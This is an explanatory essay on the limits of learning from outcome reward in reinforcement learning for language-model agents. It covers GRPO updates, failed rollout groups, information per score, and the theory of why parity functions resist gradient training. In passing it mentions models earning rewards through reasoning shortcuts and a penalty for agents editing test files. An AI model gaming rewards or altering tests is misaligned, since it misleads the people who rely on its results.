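# Which capabilities cannot be learned from outcome reward, and what this means for forecasting what AI agents can do

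## What does a learner find out from outcome reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by making attempts and receiving scores for them. Since about 2024, AI companies have applied it on a large scale to language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They use it especially for agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns by running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. Often the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result, such as whether the tests pass or the answer matches the key.

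Training on outcome reward accounts for much of what agents can do. *T1* (2026) trained an agent to use a computer's command line. Imitating demonstrations raised the model's benchmark score by 5.6 percentage points, and reinforcement learning raised it by a further 14.6. Yet agents seem unable to learn some very simple rules from this kind of training. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have failed at Nim, a children's game of taking counters from heaps. Which skills agents cannot learn this way, and whether a list of them would help forecast what agents can do, depends first on how much an agent can learn from a single score.

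### The base model and its attempts

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is called the base model. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, though developers often train it to imitate worked examples first.

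After that, training moves to a new stage, which *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes as guess-and-check. The model generates guesses, a reward function scores them, and training weights each guess by its score. One complete guess, from first token to last, is called a rollout. On a maths problem, a rollout consists of a chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps the model writes out before it answers, followed by the answer.

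An agent's rollouts are longer. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. A rollout there takes dozens of turns. In each turn, the model writes some Python, runs it and reads the output. Hidden tests then check the final result, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

### One update, step by step

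A policy gradient method trains a model by making rewarded rollouts more likely and others less likely. ("Policy" here means the model as a chooser of actions.) One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

1. The model makes several rollouts at the same problem, say eight.
2. The reward function scores each one, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_8$.
3. The procedure compares each reward with the group average, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

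$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. It shifts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces rollout $y_i$ on problem $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability. The advantage $A_i$ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $A_i$ is negative. Suppose two of the eight rollouts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successes more probable and the failures less probable. The updated model then produces a new group of rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

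Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. If an agent deletes the wrong file on turn 3, restores it on turn 9 and finishes the job on turn 40, the update strengthens the deletion just as it strengthens the repair. GRPO learns which steps are useful only from averages over many rollouts, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, while useless ones appear about equally often in both.

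### When every attempt fails

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward and the average are 0, so every advantage is 0, and so is the sum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this for the part of the update that comes from the reward. Other terms, such as a penalty for drifting away from the base model, still affect the update, but they don't steer the model towards a solution. The sum is also zero when every rollout succeeds, but this matters less because the model can already do the problem.

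Punishing a group of eight failed rollouts makes those eight less likely, but the freed probability goes to whatever else the model was inclined to produce, which on a hopeless problem is mostly other wrong rollouts. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a project on models for operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), tested this fix and two others for uninformative groups over 200 updates. The project kept the ordinary group average in its main recipe, along with graded scores for different kinds of failure.

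So a problem teaches something only when its group is mixed. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group of size $G$ is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

which for rare successes is close to $Gp$, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, note. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of eight contains a success about 0.08% of the time, or once in 1,250 groups. The other 1,249 cost as much computing and give no direction.

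Larger groups of attempts help, up to a point. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, Pu and colleagues calculate that a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. For a group of 32, the chance is 81%. They enlarged the groups, kept hard tasks that earlier projects had dropped as harmful, and made some changes for stability. Their 14-billion-parameter model then gained more than 50 points on AppWorld from outcome reward alone. This is good evidence that some supposed limits were due to too few attempts. But if the model solves a task only once in 10,000 attempts, an 80% chance of a mixed group takes about 16,000 attempts at that task for a single update.

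Researchers usually measure whether a model can succeed at all with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts succeeds. For independent attempts at one problem, each with success probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, which can be far higher than $p$. Cai and colleagues sampled a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and its average score was 1.1% with one attempt and 40% with 256. The model could occasionally solve many of the problems it seemed unable to solve, and reinforcement learning can learn from occasional successes.

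This arithmetic covers one problem at one moment, but a training run mixes thousands of problems, and practice on the ones a model sometimes solves may raise its success rate on the rest. How often this happens has to be measured. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across its training runs, checkpoints with a larger share of problems with no correct rollouts tended to perform worse on tests (a correlation of −0.86). This fits the arithmetic but doesn't establish cause, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

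### Long tasks and scores for single steps

Long tasks easily produce success rates as low as 1 in 10,000. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of its attempts, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, and about two in three groups of eight attempts contain a success. An agent that gets each step right 50% of the time finishes about one attempt in a million, so about one group in 131,000 contains a success.

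The calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally hard. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same assumption, but its experiments show that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. The figures therefore illustrate how steeply success can fall, but they can't be used to predict how a particular agent will perform.

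A process reward scores the intermediate steps of an attempt, so it can separate attempts that have the same outcome. If the trainer scores the first step separately, eight rollouts by the 50% agent receive differing scores on that step more than 99% of the time, and learning can begin at once. *RLVP* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts to fix a bug all fail the hidden test, so outcome reward alone produces no update. Adding a bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for destructive commands or editing the test files, gives the four attempts different scores.

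Rewarding individual steps requires someone to know what a good step looks like. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that a reward for each correct step can lead a model to produce more steps than it needs. Pu and colleagues could have given partial credit for the fraction of hidden tests passed, but they chose all-or-nothing scoring because an attempt can pass some tests with an approach that is wrong overall.

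### Counting the bits

Several writers have estimated how much information a score provides. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL) token by token. In pretraining, each token can provide at most about 16 bits of information, and perhaps 3 once the model predicts well. In RL, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per rollout, and the essay estimates that a rollout takes over 10,000 tokens for reasoning problems and perhaps a million for long agent tasks.

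Even one bit is the best case. The essay *bits per sample* uses the standard formula for the information in a yes-or-no result:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward gives an average of 1 bit per attempt at a success rate of 50%, about 0.29 bits at 5%, and 0.0015 bits at 1 in 10,000. Seeing the correct answer would give $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the success rate, or about 13 bits at 1 in 10,000.

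Reinforcement learning works very well even though outcome reward carries so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that strong gains often appear within ten updates. It offers an explanation, which it labels speculative, that most of the bits in pretraining concern details of wording irrelevant to the task, while the one bit in the score concerns exactly what the trainer wants. This seems right as far as it goes, and the Oxford essay allows for it, since its figures are upper limits and much of the text on the internet is worth little. But the base model still has to succeed some of the time, as the 2026 essay accepts outright. A few relevant bits can make a small, precise change to a capable model, but they can't teach it a language from nothing.

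### The parity function

Rare success is one obstacle to learning, but another can appear even when success is common. The standard example is parity. A parity function takes a string of bits and returns 1 if a chosen set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, if the chosen set is all five positions, there are three ones, so the parity is 1. If the set is the first, second and fourth positions, there are two ones, so the parity is 0. The learner sees the strings and the answers but isn't told which positions are in the set.

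Computing the parity is trivial once the learner knows the set, and a chain of thought makes it even easier. If the set is all five positions, the learner writes down the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, and the last entry is the answer.

A learner that guesses immediately, without working out the answer, gets almost no guidance from outcome reward on this problem, even though the problem is ideal for training by the measures above. The learner is right half the time, so groups of eight attempts almost always include both right and wrong answers, and each score carries a full bit of information. But changing any one of the chosen bits flips the answer, so a learner with a partly correct idea of which bits were chosen still does no better than chance. The average rewards that a policy gradient relies on are therefore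 almost the same for a partly correct idea as for a random guess.

### Four meanings of "cannot be learned"

Agents that fail for different reasons look much the same from the outside. People say a skill "cannot be learned" from outcome reward in at least four situations, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

The network may be unable to represent the rule, meaning that no setting of its parameters computes it. A mathematical proof that no such setting exists, or an explicit construction of one, settles the question. Tsilivis and colleagues cite a construction showing that a shallow version of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, can compute the parity of any number of bits.

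Gradient training can also fail to find a rule that the network is able to represent. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of 50 bits, with three quarters of the examples showing only the answer, the models' most probable responses were still no more accurate than chance after about ten million examples of next-token training. They attribute the failure to the number of examples that such training needs, not to the size of the network. The evidence here consists of theorems and failed training runs. The theorems cover whole classes of training methods but depend on their assumptions, while each failed run is evidence about only one method and one training budget.

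In other cases no attempt ever succeeds, so nothing is reinforced. Counting successes can identify these cases, but a run of failures doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. A finding of no successes also applies only to the base model tested. A hint in the prompt, a few worked solutions or better pretraining can make some attempts succeed, and the ordinary update can then reinforce them.

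Finally, the reward may not measure the skill. Training can then show mixed groups and rising scores but teach something else. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* notes that scoring the final number favours correct answers whatever the reasoning, including shortcuts. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models for medical questions, likewise notes that a correct answer shows little about whether the model's steps were faithful to the evidence. Extra rollouts don't fix this problem, and the reward curve doesn't reveal it. Detecting it requires a separate test of the skill, such as grading the steps against the evidence, as *FaithMed* does.

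## Why is parity easy to compute but hard to learn?

To see why gradient training fails on parity, suppose someone secretly chooses a set of positions in a 50-bit string. There are $2^{50}$ possible sets, or about $1.13 \times 10^{15}$. The learner receives random 50-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of the bits in those positions, and has to predict the labels of new strings. Most of the theory concerns labelled examples like these, and learning from rewards for sampled attempts raises further questions.

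### Finding the hidden set with equations

Simple algebra finds the set quickly. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is in the hidden set and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives one equation,

$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_{50}x_{50} = y \pmod 2$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ are the bits of the string and $y$ is its label. Gaussian elimination, the ordinary method for simultaneous equations, adds equations together so that unknowns cancel. With three bits, suppose 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0. The equations are $s_1+s_2=1$, $s_2+s_3=1$ and $s_1+s_2+s_3=0$. Adding $s_1+s_2=1$ to $s_1+s_2+s_3=0$ leaves $s_3=1$. It follows that $s_2=0$ and $s_1=1$, so the hidden set contains the outer two positions.

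For 50 bits, 50 random examples determine the set about 29% of the time. Otherwise, some of the equations follow from the others. With 60 examples, the method fails less than once in a thousand tries, and a laptop can run it in an instant. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) gives the general requirement for $n$ bits as $n$ examples plus a number of order $\log n$.

So 60 clean labels are enough to identify one set among $10^{15}$. Gradient training usually gets millions of the same kind of labels and still fails, so the obstacle must be the method. Gaussian elimination adds particular examples together so that terms cancel exactly. Gradient training averages examples instead, and for parity the averages contain almost no information about the set.

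### Learning from averages only

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s as a way to design learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives the standard definition. An SQ algorithm never receives an example. It submits a query, which consists of a function $q(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance $\tau$. The reply can be any number $v$ that satisfies

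$$\left|\,v - \mathbb{E}[q(x,y)]\,\right| \le \tau$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled strings. A query might concern, for instance, how often the third bit is 1 and the label is also 1.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman point out in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that averaging over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples is enough to answer a query. A tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, and a tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million. An SQ algorithm is efficient if the number of queries and $1/\tau$ both grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

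Gradient descent fits this description closely. Each entry of the gradient is an average, over the examples, of how a small change in one parameter would change the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Training a network with a million parameters therefore involves a million statistical queries at every step. The answers are accurate only to within some tolerance because of sampling error and rounding.

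### How few candidates one query can single out

The argument is easier to follow with +1 in place of the bit 0 and −1 in place of the bit 1. The parity of a set $S$ then becomes a product:

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

The correlation between two parities is the average of $\chi_S(x)\chi_T(x)$. Any position in both sets contributes $x_i^2 = 1$ and drops out. What remains is the parity of the positions that belong to only one of the two sets, and over uniformly random strings that parity is +1 exactly as often as −1. So for any two different sets,

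$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)] = 0$$

A partly correct guess scores no better than chance. A guess that includes 24 of the 25 hidden positions gives the correct parity for exactly half of all strings, the same as a guess that includes none of them.

Every query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that measures the correlation between the label and some function $h(x)$, with values between −1 and 1. Only the correlation can reveal anything about the hidden set. Since the parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular directions in space, and Pythagoras' theorem limits how far $h$ can point along all of them together:

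$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[h(x)\chi_S(x)]^2 = \mathbb{E}[h(x)^2] \le 1$$

If $h$ has a correlation larger than $\tau$ in absolute value with $m$ different parities, the squared correlations sum to at least $m\tau^2$. That sum is at most 1, so $m$ is at most $1/\tau^2$. For every other candidate, the true correlation is within $\tau$ of zero, so zero is an allowed reply. A reply of zero therefore eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates out of $2^n$.

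With 50 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of the $1.13 \times 10^{15}$ candidates. Eliminating them all takes over a billion queries, and each additional bit doubles the number of queries.

Blum, Furst, Jackson, Kearns, Mansour and Rudich extended this reasoning to other kinds of rule in 1994. They defined the SQ dimension of a class of functions, which in Reyzin's version is the largest number $d$ such that the class contains $d$ functions whose correlations with each other are all at most $1/d$. An algorithm that uses tolerance $\tau$ then needs at least

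$$\frac{d\tau^2 - 1}{2}$$

queries to learn the class with accuracy even slightly better than chance. All $2^n$ parities are uncorrelated, so their SQ dimension is $2^n$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the consequence as a choice between exponentially many queries and exponentially small tolerance.

These formulas describe how the minimum number of queries grows, and at 50 bits that minimum is too low to rule out learning by a large network. A network with a billion parameters computes a billion averages, or queries, in one step. Its parameters would have to happen to test different groups of parities, which ordinary network design doesn't arrange but the theorem allows. At 100 bits the bound alone makes learning impractical, because the minimum rises to about $10^{24}$ queries, which would take the same network about $10^{15}$ steps.

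### Nearly the same gradient for every answer

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied the same idea to the gradient directly. Fix the parameters $w$ of a network at any values. Now compute the gradient that training would follow for each possible hidden set, and measure how much these gradients differ. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the collection of candidate functions and $F_h$ is the average loss when $h$ is the true one, their theorem gives

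$$\mathbb{E}_h \left\| \nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla F_{h'}(w) \right\|^2 \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

Here $G(w)^2$ bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output and doesn't depend on the hidden set. The theorem requires the candidates to be uncorrelated, and it covers the squared loss and the usual classification losses.

For the squared loss, the proof starts from the gradient, which is the average of $(p_w(x) - h(x))\nabla p_w(x)$, where $p_w(x)$ is the network's output. Only the term with $h(x)$ depends on the hidden set. Each entry of that term is a correlation between $h$ and a function that is the same for every candidate, so Pythagoras' theorem again limits the sum of the squared correlations over all candidates. Averaging over the $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates gives the division by $|\mathcal{H}|$.

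For 50 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer is typically $G$ divided by the square root of $1.13 \times 10^{15}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}\,G$. Relative rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic can be as large as about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Reducing the sampling error to the size of that part of the gradient would take about $10^{15}$ examples. Training therefore follows almost the same path whichever set is the true one. Adding layers doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem holds for any architecture.

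Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer ten times as wide as the input, which is enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

Abbe and Sandon generated 1,000 pictures of a 13-by-13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half, and trained a network to tell whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network memorised the labels of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have recovered the rule from fewer than 200 of the training pictures.

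*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of models for which it can rule out the way people often imagine training fails, by getting stuck in a local minimum. A local minimum is a setting of the parameters from which every small change makes the loss worse. The models, called tree tensor networks, combine inputs by multiplication up the branches of a tree, and they can represent every parity. The paper proves that any local minimum whose parameters are as small as possible is also the best solution overall, and the proofs of its two main theorems are computer-checked.

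The difficulty in tree tensor networks comes from flat regions. Near a half-learned parity of $n$ bits, the improvement within a small distance $r$ shrinks at least as fast as $r^{n/2}$. With 50 bits and $r = 0.1$, that is about $10^{-25}$. Tree tensor networks are much simpler than the networks used in practice, so this proves that the mechanism can occur, but not that transformers fail in the same way. The result is consistent with the gradient variance calculation, and it suggests why a loss curve for parity typically stays level instead of settling at a wrong answer.

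### Wrong labels defeat the equations too

Gaussian elimination works only if the labels are right. If a random 10% of them are wrong, averages can still be estimated, because the errors shrink every correlation with the labels to 80% of its former value, and a larger sample makes up for the loss. Kearns proved that any class an SQ algorithm can learn efficiently can also be learned efficiently from randomly mislabelled data.

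Equations fare much worse, because adding equations also adds up their errors. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show that the sum of $s$ labels is correct with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1-2\eta)^s$$

Solving for one unknown among 50 typically involves adding about 25 equations. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 25 labels is right only 50.2% of the time, so the solution is barely better than a coin flip.

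Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise. It is still manageable at 50 bits. If one picks 50 examples at random, none will have a wrong label about 0.5% of the time, so one can keep picking 50 examples, solving the equations and testing each solution on fresh examples. The true set of bits will agree with about 90% of the labels and a wrong set with about half. A few hundred tries should be enough. But at 500 bits, the chance of picking 500 examples with no wrong labels is about one in $8 \times 10^{22}$.

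Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a better method for large $n$. Their algorithm collects many examples, sorts them by their last block of bits and adds pairs with the same block, which turns that block into zeros. Repeating this for the other blocks eventually leaves strings with a single 1, and each string's label indicates whether that position is in the hidden set. Each string is the sum of relatively few original examples, so its label is still right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many strings with the 1 in the same position can recover the answer. The running time and the number of examples both grow as $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is only slightly better than trying every set.

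This algorithm dates from 2000, and researchers still use it. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) begins its proof with it. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, list it among the best known, along with a method that uses fewer examples but takes longer to run, $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes that are secure only if no one can learn noisy parities efficiently.

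There is a theorem that SQ algorithms can't learn clean parities efficiently, but it doesn't cover other methods, such as Gaussian elimination. The hardness of noisy parities is a conjecture, but if true, it would apply to every method.

### A single fixed rule

The SQ bound shows that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn every parity, but it doesn't show that any particular parity is hard for every such algorithm. If the hidden set is fixed in advance, say as all 50 positions, an algorithm can output the parity of those bits without making any queries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the random choice of the set, and note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

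Many rules that people want a machine to discover, such as the winning strategy of a game, are fixed in this way. Ordinary networks fail on fixed parities, including the parity of all the squares in Abbe and Sandon's pictures.

Symmetry explains part of this. A network that starts from independent random weights treats all positions alike, so the parity of a particular 25 of the 50 positions is no easier to learn than the parity of a random 25. There are about $1.26 \times 10^{14}$ such sets, and the argument about uncorrelated candidates applies to them. But only one set contains all 50 positions, so the argument gives no reason to expect the full parity to be hard to learn.

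Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved failure for any fixed parity over enough bits, including the full one, in a restricted setting:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.
- The starting weights come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero.
- The training method is perturbed gradient descent, which follows the exact average gradient over all strings and adds Gaussian noise at each step.
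- The loss is linear. It equals minus the correlation between the output and the parity, so it is 0 for a useless network and −1 for a perfect one.

A network of this type with $|S|+1$ hidden units can represent the parity of a set $S$ exactly. But Shoshani and Shamir prove that, with high probability, training leaves the loss within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of zero unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in $|S|$.

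The proof is about a single hidden unit, which is active for some strings and inactive for others. The gradient for its weights depends on how well this pattern correlates with the parity. For random Gaussian weights and no offset, the average squared correlation is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$, which for 100 bits is less than $10^{-10}$. The added noise is therefore larger than the gradient for almost all weights, so the weights follow a random walk. Some weights have a large gradient, such as equal weights on every position in $S$, but the walk is extremely unlikely to come near them.

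The constants in this theorem are loose. For a parity of 50 bits, the guaranteed probability of failure drops to zero after about 14 steps, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee for long training runs only when $|S|$ is several hundred or more. Networks in the experiments already fail at about 30 bits, which suggests that the true threshold is much lower. Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result for the more common squared loss, but only for a single ReLU unit. They left open the squared loss for a full hidden layer and training on sampled examples, which is how people train networks in practice.

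The choice of starting weights matters a great deal. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, started the hidden layer of a ReLU network with weights of exactly +1 or −1, chosen at random. Gradient descent then learns the full parity perfectly, and with enough hidden units it needs only one step. The sum that reaches a hidden unit determines how many bits of the string differ in sign from the unit's weights. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity of the string, apart from a sign that depends only on the weights, so the hidden layer has already computed what the output layer needs.

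This result is sensitive to the starting weights. The proof allows random changes to them only up to the order of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of bits. If the starting weights are Gaussian, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a little noise does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps. So whether a fixed parity is learnable depends on the network, starting weights and training method, and any claim that gradient descent can't learn the full parity should name all three.

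### Exact gradients and small batches

All the proofs of failure assume that the gradient is slightly inaccurate. Abbe and Sandon's 2018 paper found that exponentially small noise in the gradient is enough to make gradient descent fail on random parities. By contrast, errors that small in the labels would not harm Gaussian elimination. But the argument needs some inaccuracy. Abbe and Sandon also argued that training on one example at a time can learn parities, given exact arithmetic and carefully chosen starting weights.

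Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, worked out how the result depends on the noise and on the batch, the group of examples that training averages at each step. For a batch of $m$ examples and noise of size $\sigma$, the error rate on new examples satisfies

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}$$

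CP stands for cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn target functions. For random parities, it equals $2^{-n}$. $J$ is the total gradient, weighted by step size, that the network would accumulate if the labels were random. When the subtracted term is close to zero, the error rate is close to that of guessing.

With a very large batch and many bits, the bracket is tiny and learning is impossible. With a million examples per batch, though, the bracket raised to the power 1/4 is about 0.03, so the bound rules anything out only if $J$ is less than about 16 times the noise. With one example per batch, this factor is about 1, and the bound rules nothing out unless the noise is larger than the accumulated gradients.

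The bound disappears because a gradient from one example can carry the whole example into the weights. The same paper proves that training on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, provided someone designs the network and its starting weights for that purpose. The design doesn't depend on the function to be learned. For parity, such a network can run Gaussian elimination on the examples it has stored.

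Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, extended this to larger batches. Let $b$ be the number of examples in a batch and $\rho$ the precision of the gradient, meaning the size of the steps to which the arithmetic rounds it. Their result has two parts:

$$b\rho < \tfrac{1}{8} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{can imitate any efficient learner}$$

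$$b\rho^2 > C\log(Tp/\delta) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no stronger than an SQ algorithm}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $p$ the number of parameters, $\delta$ a small allowance for error and $C$ a constant.

The imitation works by recovering single examples from averages. In a batch of 100, the share of examples whose first bit is 1 must be a multiple of 1/100, so a precise enough average gives the exact count. The procedure picks a value for the first bit, counts the examples in a new batch that match it, then extends the pattern to two bits, three bits and so on. When exactly one example in a batch matches the pattern, the procedure can read the rest of that example from the averages, one bit at a time. Even gradient descent on the full data set can do this if the arithmetic is precise enough.

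This result refutes the broad claim that gradient descent can't learn parity, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn it. The construction in effect programs a computer into the network's weights and uses gradient updates to feed it input. No standard way of choosing starting weights would produce this by accident. Shoshani and Shamir accept the result but still conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of architectures to learn, though nobody has yet worked out the limits of that class.

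### Which assumptions hold in real training?

Precision is the assumption that real training least clearly meets. Much current training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about 8 significant bits, which corresponds very roughly to $\rho = 2^{-8}$. At that precision, training can in principle imitate any learner if batches have up to about 30 examples, while the proof that training is no stronger than an SQ algorithm needs batches in the millions. Neither theorem applies to a batch of 1,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same batch is well inside the range where imitation is possible. The comparison is crude, because computers round relative to the size of each number, but it shows that the SQ bound doesn't strictly cover many ordinary training runs.

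Assuming random starting weights excludes the specially programmed networks. The assumption is realistic for a network trained from scratch, but not for reinforcement learning on a language model, which starts from pretrained weights.

Whether simple averages can find the hidden rule depends on how the inputs are distributed. Two parities are exactly uncorrelated only if every bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Suppose each bit is 1 only 5% of the time and the hidden set has 25 of the 50 positions. In the +1 and −1 notation, the average of the label times a single bit is $0.9^{24} \approx 0.080$ for a position in the set and $0.9^{26} \approx 0.065$ for any other position. A few hundred thousand examples are enough to tell the two apart, so simple averages can find a rule that they could not find from uniform strings. If each bit is 1 a quarter of the time,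 the same averages are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which are again too small to reveal the rule in practice.

The number of candidates also matters. If the learner knows that the hidden set has only three of the 50 positions, there are 19,600 possibilities, and gradient training can succeed. A parity is hard to learn when the hidden set is large, the inputs are close to uniform and the network starts with no useful structure. There is strong evidence that standard networks fail in those conditions, but it combines theorems about simplified training with experiments on real training. No single theorem covers a transformer trained on sampled batches.

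## Which other tasks give no sign of partial progress?

Gradient training fails on parity because getting part of the rule right does not improve the score. Other tasks share this property to different degrees, and the degree largely determines how long training takes. The mildest case is a parity with only a few hidden positions. Ordinary networks do learn it, but they appear to make no progress for most of the training run.

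### Sparse parity

A sparse parity depends on only $k$ of the $n$ bits, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The number of possible sets of $k$ bits grows roughly as $n^k$ for small $k$. With 50 bits, there are 1,225 pairs but about 10 billion sets of ten. About $k \log n$ examples contain enough information to identify the right set, but the SQ bound means a learner restricted to averages needs on the order of $n^k$ queries.

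Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on strings of $n$ = 10, 20 or 30 bits with $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 hidden positions. Fifteen network designs each found the hidden positions within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs at the best learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$, and somewhat faster than that on larger problems.

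In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly fell to zero. Barak and colleagues give good reasons to think that training was not a random search that eventually got lucky, even though it looks like one. A random search sometimes succeeds on its first few tries, but none of a million training runs succeeded early. Runs that began from the same weights took similar times to succeed even when they saw different examples. Making the network wider, which would let a random search test more candidates at once, stopped helping beyond a certain width.

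The gradient contains a small amount of information about which positions are hidden. For a single ReLU unit with all its weights equal to 1, and a parity of four hidden positions out of 51, the average gradient has a size of about 0.0011 for the weight on a hidden position and 0.00007 for the weight on any other position. Telling these apart takes on the order of a million examples, which training supplies over many steps. The weights on the hidden positions slowly grow larger than the others, but the network's answers improve only when those weights are large enough. With ten hidden positions, the difference shrinks to about 0.000001, and detecting it takes around a trillion examples.

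Barak and colleagues also tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance rose gradually while the error stayed flat, and it behaved differently when the network trained on noise. So a network may be learning even while its error stays flat. But someone who sees only the error curve can't distinguish a run that will succeed at step 90,000 from one that never will.

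Sparse parities seem to get harder for transformers to learn as the input grows. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained a small four-layer transformer on a range of simple tasks. It learned sparse parity, but at each length from 64 bits upwards, at most one run in 25 succeeded.

### Learning one variable at a time

Some rules contain a parity and are still easy, because they also contain simpler parts that lead up to it. Compare two functions of three hidden variables, each +1 or −1, among $d$ input variables:

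$$f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\qquad g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

The first is a sparse parity, and the second is called a staircase because each term adds one variable to the previous term. The table gives the lowest average squared error a learner can reach once it has found some of the variables.

| Variables found | Error on $x_1x_2x_3$ | Error on $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 |
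| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

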